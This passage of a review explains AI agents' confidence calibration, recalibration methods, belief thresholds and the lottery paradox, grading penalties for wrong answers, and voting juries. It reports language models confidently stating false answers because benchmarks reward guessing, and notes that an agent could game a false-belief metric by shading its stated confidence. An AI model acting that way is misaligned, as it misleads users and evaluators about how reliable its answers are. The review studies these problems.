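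The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the subject, because the model used search only for factual questions and code only for maths. It also tested only one small model. Xuan and colleagues later trained three small models with rewards for both correct answers and well-calibrated confidence, and cut the calibration error of search agents by up to 68 percent.

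### Predicting success from activity and past results

Zhang and colleagues predict an agent's success from its token probabilities over the whole run. They summarise the run with 48 numbers, such as how uncertain the early steps were and how quickly the uncertainty changed, and fit a simple formula to past successes and failures. On the graduate-level science questions, this method had a calibration error of 0.102, compared with 0.454 for stated confidence, and an AUROC of 0.706, compared with 0.593. On the hardest questions, the error fell from 0.656 to 0.031, but the AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644. Most of that drop in error probably came from fitting the formula to runs that nearly always failed.

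*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, September 2026) studied the internal activity of three small coding models from 2023 and 2024 on three kinds of task. One of its methods, the action probe, averages the activity at the points where the agent chooses an action and trains a probe on the result. Another measures how the activity changes from step to step. In each of the nine combinations of model and task, one of these two methods had the best AUROC. The table compares the action probe with recalibrated token probabilities in four of these combinations.

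| Model and task | Token probability: AUROC, calibration error | Action probe: AUROC, calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B, system commands | 0.627, 0.112 | 0.814, 0.070 |
| Qwen 14B, database queries | 0.624, 0.018 | 0.842, 0.055 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, system commands | 0.482, 0.006 | 0.650, 0.042 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, Python programs | 0.520, 0.002 | 0.784, 0.040 |

In three of these rows, token probability had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe but was much worse at picking out failures. For DeepSeek on system commands, token probability's Brier score was 0.175, almost exactly what a tester would get by predicting the overall success rate of 22.5 percent for every task. Mammen and colleagues trained and tested each probe on the same kind of task, and the results of Yax and colleagues are a reason to expect probes to do worse on other kinds.

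In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (October 2026), Hathidara used an agent's own results to train its stated confidence. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, to carry out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. At each step, it stated the probability that the whole attempt would succeed. When the attempt ended, each estimate received a reward based on the Brier score.

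The calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Much of this came from learning how rarely the agent succeeded. Its average confidence over all steps dropped from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16, while only about 6 percent of steps belonged to successful attempts. (It succeeded in about 20 percent of attempts, but the failed ones ran longer.)

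Discrimination also improved, with the AUROC over the first three steps rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Before training, the agent had stated exactly 50 percent at the first step of every task in a check on 64 tasks with the random choice of words switched off. Afterwards, its confidence at the first step reflected which kinds of task it was likely to fail. But its confidence still didn't show when a particular attempt was going wrong, and Hathidara found no clear improvement from training when comparing good and bad attempts at the same task.

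In a second simulation, TextWorld, the trained agent did become better at separating successful from failed attempts at the same task during the first three steps, but the advantage disappeared over the full attempt. Hathidara suggests that further progress will require training that contrasts different attempts at the same task. If an agent always succeeds at one task and always fails at another, it can earn a good score by recognising the task, without tracking how its work is going.

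## What a belief-strength threshold selects

People who rely on an agent's confidence often have to turn it into a yes or a no, as when a developer decides which of a chatbot's answers to show or a doctor decides whether a diagnosis is certain enough to treat. They usually set a threshold, which a belief's strength must pass before they count the belief or act on it. Researchers use one whenever they report a figure such as "the share of strong beliefs that are false". The share of all beliefs that pass is the coverage. With a threshold of 0.9, the agent with 1,000 beliefs has a coverage of 30 percent.

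### Belief as credence above a threshold

One reason to use a threshold is that outright belief might be a high credence. The philosopher Richard Foley named this view the Lockean thesis, after John Locke, who wrote about degrees of assent. The threshold can't be below 0.5, or a person could believe both that it will rain and that it won't. Titelbaum thought he was likely to go to the office but didn't believe he would, which suggests that the threshold should be higher than 0.5.

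In *Belief as Willingness to Bet*, van Eijck and Renne (2014) derive thresholds from bets. Suppose a ticket costs $9 and pays $10 if a proposition is true. A person with credence P expects to gain 10P − 9 dollars, which is positive only if P is above 0.9. Willingness to buy the ticket therefore amounts to believing the proposition at a threshold of 0.9. But a ticket can have any price, so the argument gives a different kind of belief for every threshold and no reason to single out one of them as what "belief" means.

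The best-known problem for the Lockean thesis is the lottery paradox, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg published in 1961. Suppose the threshold is 0.99, and a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and one winner. A person's credence that any given ticket will lose is 0.999, so she believes of each ticket that it will lose. If she may combine her beliefs, she also believes that all the tickets will lose, although she is certain that one will win. The same problem arises for any threshold below 1 if the lottery is large enough.

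Kyburg himself replied that people are not always entitled to combine their beliefs. The credence that tickets 1 to k will all lose is 1 − k/1,000, so a person can combine nine of these beliefs and stay above 0.99, but not ten. Van Eijck and Renne see nothing paradoxical in this, since a combination of uncertain claims is usually less probable than each claim alone. They also show that some ordinary logic still holds, in that a person who believes A and is certain that A implies B will also believe B.

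David Makinson's 1965 preface paradox supports Kyburg's reply. An author may believe every sentence in her book and still expect the book to contain a mistake. If she has a credence of 0.99 in each of 100 independent claims, her credence that all are true is only about 0.37. The drawback of the reply is that she can't safely use many of her beliefs together as premises, which is much of what people want beliefs for.

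Other philosophers keep the rule that beliefs can be combined and deny that she believes ticket 1 will lose. Dana Nelkin argued in 2000 that statistics alone can't justify such a belief. People readily believe a newspaper's report that a ticket lost, even if misprints are more common than winning tickets. If this view is right, belief depends on the kind of evidence as well as the credence, so the Lockean thesis is false.

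Hannes Leitgeb's reply keeps a link between belief and credence by requiring the credence to stay high whatever the person might learn that is compatible with her beliefs. If she learned that the winner was either ticket 1 or ticket 2, her credence that ticket 1 would lose would fall from 0.999 to 0.5, so she doesn't believe it will lose. But if the only question she considers is whether ticket 1 will win, she can't learn anything like that, and she may believe that it will lose. What she believes therefore depends on how finely she divides up the possibilities, which many people find hard to accept. A threshold of 1 would also solve the paradox, but the agent with 1,000 beliefs would then believe nothing.

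A tester who only counts how many beliefs are true can ignore most of this dispute. In the lottery, the person has 1,000 beliefs above 0.99, and 999 of them are true, which accurately reflects how often the person is right. But it would be a mistake to treat all the beliefs above the threshold as a single consistent description of the world.

### Thresholds from costs

Decision theory gives a threshold that doesn't depend on what belief is. Let x be the loss from acting on a false belief and 1 − x the loss from failing to act on a true one, in units chosen so that the two losses add up to 1. For someone with credence p, the expected losses are

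acting: (1 − p)x

not acting: p(1 − x).

The loss from acting minus the loss from not acting is x − p. Acting is therefore at least as good whenever p is at least x.

If carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 1 and getting soaked is a loss of 4, the threshold x is 1/5, so a person should take the umbrella when the chance of rain is at least 20 percent, even if she doesn't believe it will rain. In the earlier example of the agent with 1,000 beliefs, acting on a true belief gains 1 and acting on a false one loses 9, so x is 0.9.

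These thresholds differ between users, so a test at a single threshold may suit only some of them. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) reviews papers from three machine-learning conferences and finds that most evaluate predictions at one fixed threshold or only on the highest-ranked cases. It recommends the Brier score or the logarithmic score when the evaluator doesn't know which thresholds people will use. This fits Levinstein's derivation of the Brier score as an average loss over all thresholds.

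### Thresholds set by a grading rule

An exam can set a threshold through its marking scheme. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and "I don't know" earns 0. A candidate who is right with probability p expects p − (1 − p)L points from answering, which is above zero only if

p > L / (1 + L).

An examiner who wants candidates to answer only when their confidence is above t should therefore set the penalty L to t/(1 − t). The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. With no penalty, the threshold is 0 and a candidate should answer every question.

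Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that developers usually grade language models by giving a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Guessing is still the better strategy under this grading, because a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point.

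Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions without guessing, and each has a 20 percent chance of guessing right on any of the other 40. One model abstains on those 40, and the other guesses.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Score of the model that abstains | Expected score of the model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 68 |
| 1 | 60 | 36 |
| 3 | 60 | −28 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, the guessing model looks better although it gives 32 wrong answers and the other gives none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine of them grade each answer or requirement as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance. They doubt that extra tests for hallucinations (plausible falsehoods that a model states as fact) will help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing. They propose adding a penalty to the existing benchmarks and stating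 the threshold in each question's instructions. Several exams for people have used such penalties, including India's engineering entrance exams and older versions of the American SAT.

A later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds experiments on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. On the usual measure, the share of all questions answered correctly, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini got more than three quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors and lost points by abstaining. When the instructions stated the grading rule, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini.

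Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard on four leading models from 2025. Each model answered each question twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. With ordinary grading, this reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer watching only accuracy would have rejected it. When the instructions stated how much credit abstaining would earn, a version of the safeguard improved the score at every penalty tested. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, and would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means fewer than three quarters of the answers a model chose to give were right.

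These experiments are good evidence that ordinary grading rewards guessing, but weaker evidence that grading is the main reason models guess, because developers also train models in ways that discourage guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, says that hallucinations are not inevitable, since a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

Training can use a similar remedy. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) has a model state its confidence with each answer and includes a Brier score in the reward. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score. Because that score is proper, a model that is right with probability p does best by stating p, which gives it an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². The model still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right, but it gains almost nothing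 from a wild guess, and it loses on average if it states that guess with high confidence.

### Sixty false beliefs instead of fifteen

All these rules assume that p is the real chance of being right. If an agent is miscalibrated, a cut-off on its stated confidence selects a different set of beliefs than the user intended. The table shows this for the agent with 1,000 beliefs.

| Cut-off | Coverage | False beliefs expected from the stated strengths | Beliefs actually false |
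|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 235 | 310 |
| 0.7 | 60% | 75 | 150 |
| 0.9 | 30% | 15 | 60 |

A stricter cut-off reduces the number of false beliefs, but it makes the number expected from this agent's stated strengths less accurate, because the agent is most overconfident about its strongest beliefs. The actual number of false beliefs is 1.3 times the expected number at a cut-off of 0.5 and four times the expected number at 0.9.

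In *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured the same effect in discussions between AI agents. Copies of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, worked together on 4,181 olympiad-style maths problems. Before each turn, every agent privately gave an answer and a confidence, and the most confident agent spoke next. The 23,391 usable answers had an average confidence of 79 percent, and 52 percent of them were correct.

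A cut-off of 0.7 on the stated confidence kept 75 percent of the answers, and only 59 percent of those were right. After recalibration, the same cut-off kept 14 percent of the answers, and 91 percent of those were right. The number of wrong answers above the cut-off fell from about 7,200 to 300. The number of right answers above it also fell, from about 10,300 to 3,000, which left out three quarters of all the correct answers. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a wrong answer is.

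### How recalibration works

Recalibration replaces each stated number with a better estimate of the hit rate. Jiang and colleagues used two standard methods.

Temperature scaling adjusts every confidence with a single setting, T. It converts a confidence p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), divides by T, and converts the result back to a probability. The temperature setting that sharpens or flattens a model's word probabilities uses the same operation, but temperature scaling here acts on the finished confidence. The best T for the maths answers was 4.35. A confidence of 0.9 has log-odds of 2.20. Dividing by 4.35 gives 0.51, which converts back to a probability of about 0.62. The same calculation lowers a confidence of 0.97 to just below 0.7.

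Temperature scaling is simple, but it can't move a confidence from one side of 0.5 to the other. If an agent's answers at 0.6 are right 40 percent of the time, no temperature will lower that 0.6 to 0.4. An older method, which John Platt published in 1999, can make this correction because it also adds a constant to the log-odds.

Isotonic regression assumes only that corrected confidence never falls as stated confidence rises. It starts with the observed hit rates and averages any neighbours that are in the wrong order. Suppose an agent has given 100 answers at each of four strengths.

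| Stated confidence | Right answers out of 100 | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 80 | 0.80 |

The hit rate is lower in the 0.8 group than in the 0.7 group, so the method merges the two groups and assigns both their combined hit rate, 130 out of 200.

Both methods need a set of earlier answers already marked right or wrong. Temperature scaling fits only one number, so a fairly small set may be enough. Isotonic regression can fit many separate steps, so with few answers it may fit chance variation rather than a real pattern. The marked answers should come from questions like the ones the agent will face next, and a fair test needs questions that were not used in the fitting. Jiang and colleagues split their problems into two halves and corrected each half with a method fitted to the other.

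| Confidence | Calibration error (ECE) | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.278 | 0.302 | 0.721 |
| After temperature scaling | 0.142 | 0.242 | 0.722 |
| After isotonic regression | 0.008 | 0.208 | 0.720 |

The AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, hardly changed. Dividing log-odds by a positive number leaves every answer in the same order. Isotonic regression can create ties, as it did between 0.7 and 0.8 in the example, but can't put a less confident answer above a more confident one. (The small change after temperature scaling is possible because each half had its own temperature.)

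The reliable 14 percent of answers that recalibration identified were mostly those with the highest stated confidence, and a much higher cut-off on the original numbers would have picked out nearly the same ones. The marked answers showed where to put that cut-off, but recalibration didn't involve looking at the answers more carefully.

When confidence carries little information about correctness, recalibration does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Jiang and colleagues repeated the study with a Google model, Gemma 4 31B. On the maths problems its AUROC was 0.44, so its wrong answers tended to have slightly higher confidence than its right ones. Isotonic regression reduced the calibration error from 0.443 to 0.001 but raised the AUROC only to 0.53, by removing misleading differences in confidence. The corrected numbers must nearly all have been close to the average accuracy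 of 49 percent. Before recalibration, picking the most confident agent gave a right answer on 36 percent of turns, compared with 47 percent for picking an agent at random.

### One cut-off for several agents

The need for recalibration makes it risky to compare agents at a common cut-off, because agents that know the same things can use the scale differently. The agent with 1,000 beliefs could have a calibrated twin that holds the same beliefs in the same order, but with strengths of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 instead of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95. At a cut-off of 0.9, the original agent has 60 false strong beliefs and the twin has none, because it has no beliefs that strong. At 0.75, the original has 150 false beliefs among 600, or 25 percent, while the twin has 60 among 300, or 20 percent.

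An agent can therefore lower its "share of strong beliefs that are false" by stating lower numbers, without learning anything. This helps users who take the numbers literally, but it distorts comparisons of how well informed two agents are. A tester can remove the distortion by comparing equal shares of each agent's beliefs, such as the strongest 30 percent, which are the same 300 beliefs for both twins. That comparison cannot detect overconfidence, so the tester should also report a calibration test.

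Calibrated agents can also have different hit rates above the same cut-off. A calibrated agent's hit rate above 0.9 is the average strength of the beliefs that pass, which is usually higher than 0.9. If its strengths are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the beliefs above 0.9 have an average strength of 0.95, and 5 percent of them will be false. A calibrated agent that holds all its strong beliefs at 0.91 will be wrong about 9 percent of them, and one that holds them at 0.99 will be wrong about 1 percent. Similarly, the fact that 91 percent of the recalibrated maths answers above 0.7 were right doesn't mean that they were underconfident by 21 points.

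A hit rate above the cut-off does not prove calibration. An agent that states 99 percent confidence and is right 92 percent of the time passes a test that requires 90 percent, though it is wrong eight times as often as it claims. A better test compares the hit rate of the beliefs above the cut-off with their average strength. Kalai and colleagues describe agreement between the two as a weak form of calibration, weaker than Dawid's requirement that hit rate and strength agree at every level of strength.

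### Reporting several cut-offs

Two calibrated forecasters with equal Brier scores can suit different users. Suppose it rains on half of 1,000 days. Dora gives a 70 percent chance of rain on 500 days and 30 percent on the other 500. Emil gives 90 percent on 125 days, 10 percent on another 125, and 50 percent on the remaining 750. Both are calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.21.

Suppose a user with threshold x acts when the forecast is at least x, gaining 1 − x if it rains and losing x if it doesn't.

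| User's threshold | Total gain with Dora's forecasts | Total gain with Emil's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 300 | 312.5 |
| 0.4 | 150 | 137.5 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 37.5 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 12.5 |

Dora is more useful to people with thresholds of 0.4 or 0.6, and Emil is more useful to people with thresholds of 0.2 or 0.8. A tester could make either forecaster look better by reporting only one of these rows. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* makes the same point about people's judgments of blood cells, where two sets of judgments can separate the cells equally well overall and still support opposite decisions at different thresholds.

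Testers can avoid the problem by reporting the coverage and hit rate at several cut-offs. For the agent with 1,000 beliefs, the hit rate rises from 69 percent at full coverage to 75 percent at 60 percent coverage and 80 percent at 30 percent. Users can then see how many answers they would give up for a given gain in reliability. They can also see whether an agent's hit rate stops rising, or falls, as the cut-off goes up. Hit rates at the highest cut-offs need some caution because few beliefs are that strong.

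Kalai and colleagues propose a related test for what they call behavioural calibration, which doesn't require the model to state a probability. The tester gives the model the same questions with different stated thresholds and checks whether it answers when its chance of being right is above the threshold and abstains otherwise. The test suits cases where a stated probability would sound odd, such as being "1/365 certain" of a birthday.

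### Juries whose members may abstain

Thresholds can also decide who takes part in a group decision. Under the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, the chance that the majority is right about a yes-or-no question approaches 1 as the group grows, provided that voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong. If each of 101 voters is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. Voters who are usually wrong lower that chance, so it might help if they did not vote.

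*Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026) models agents that estimate their own reliability before deciding whether to vote. Each agent has a fixed reliability, which it doesn't know. It answers a series of practice questions, learns after each whether it was right, and updates its estimate. In the final round it votes only if its confidence that its reliability is above 0.5 passes a threshold. For example, an agent that starts with no idea of its reliability and gets three of five practice questions right will be about 66 percent confident that its reliability is above 0.5. It would vote with a threshold of 0.5 but abstain with a threshold of 0.75.

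This threshold applies to how certain an agent is that its reliability is above 0.5, rather than to the strength of a single belief. An agent that has answered a million practice questions and got 51 percent of them right is practically certain of this and will pass any reasonable threshold, but each of its answers has only a 51 percent chance of being right.

In Karge's simulations, half the agents are right 75 percent of the time and half are right 35 percent of the time, and each answers 19 practice questions before the vote. The table gives calculated results for 50 such agents, who start with no idea how reliable they are, and counts a tie as a failure.

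| Threshold for voting | Expected number of voters | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 27 | 99% |
| 0.99 | 12 | 95% |
| 0.999 | 3 | 70% |

At a threshold of 0.5, nearly all the good agents vote and more than 90% of the bad ones abstain. At 0.999, an agent has to get at least 17 of the 19 practice questions right. Most of the good agents fail to do this, and the group does slightly worse than if everyone had voted. Karge also finds in the simulations that abstention helps until the threshold becomes too strict for competent agents. Abstention helps even when the good agents start out underestimating themselves and the bad ones overestimating themselves, because practice corrects these beliefs.

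Karge also proves that the majority's chance of being right approaches 1 as the group grows, provided that the agents' average reliability stays clearly above 0.5 and competent agents always keep some minimum chance of voting. The guarantee for groups of a given size is much weaker. For the 50 agents with a threshold of 0.5, the guaranteed minimum is a 17 percent chance that the majority is right, while the actual chance is about 99 percent.

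The model assumes that agents make mistakes independently, and no language models took part in the simulations. Copies of one language model fit that assumption poorly. When every agent has the same wrong answer, a threshold can at best keep them all silent. Jiang and colleagues studied maths discussions among three copies of gpt-oss-120b, in which only about 1,200 of 11,122 turns offered a choice between right and wrong answers. Five rules for choosing an answer were right on 49 to 50 percent of the turns with a usable answer, and a perfect rule would have reached only 55 percent.
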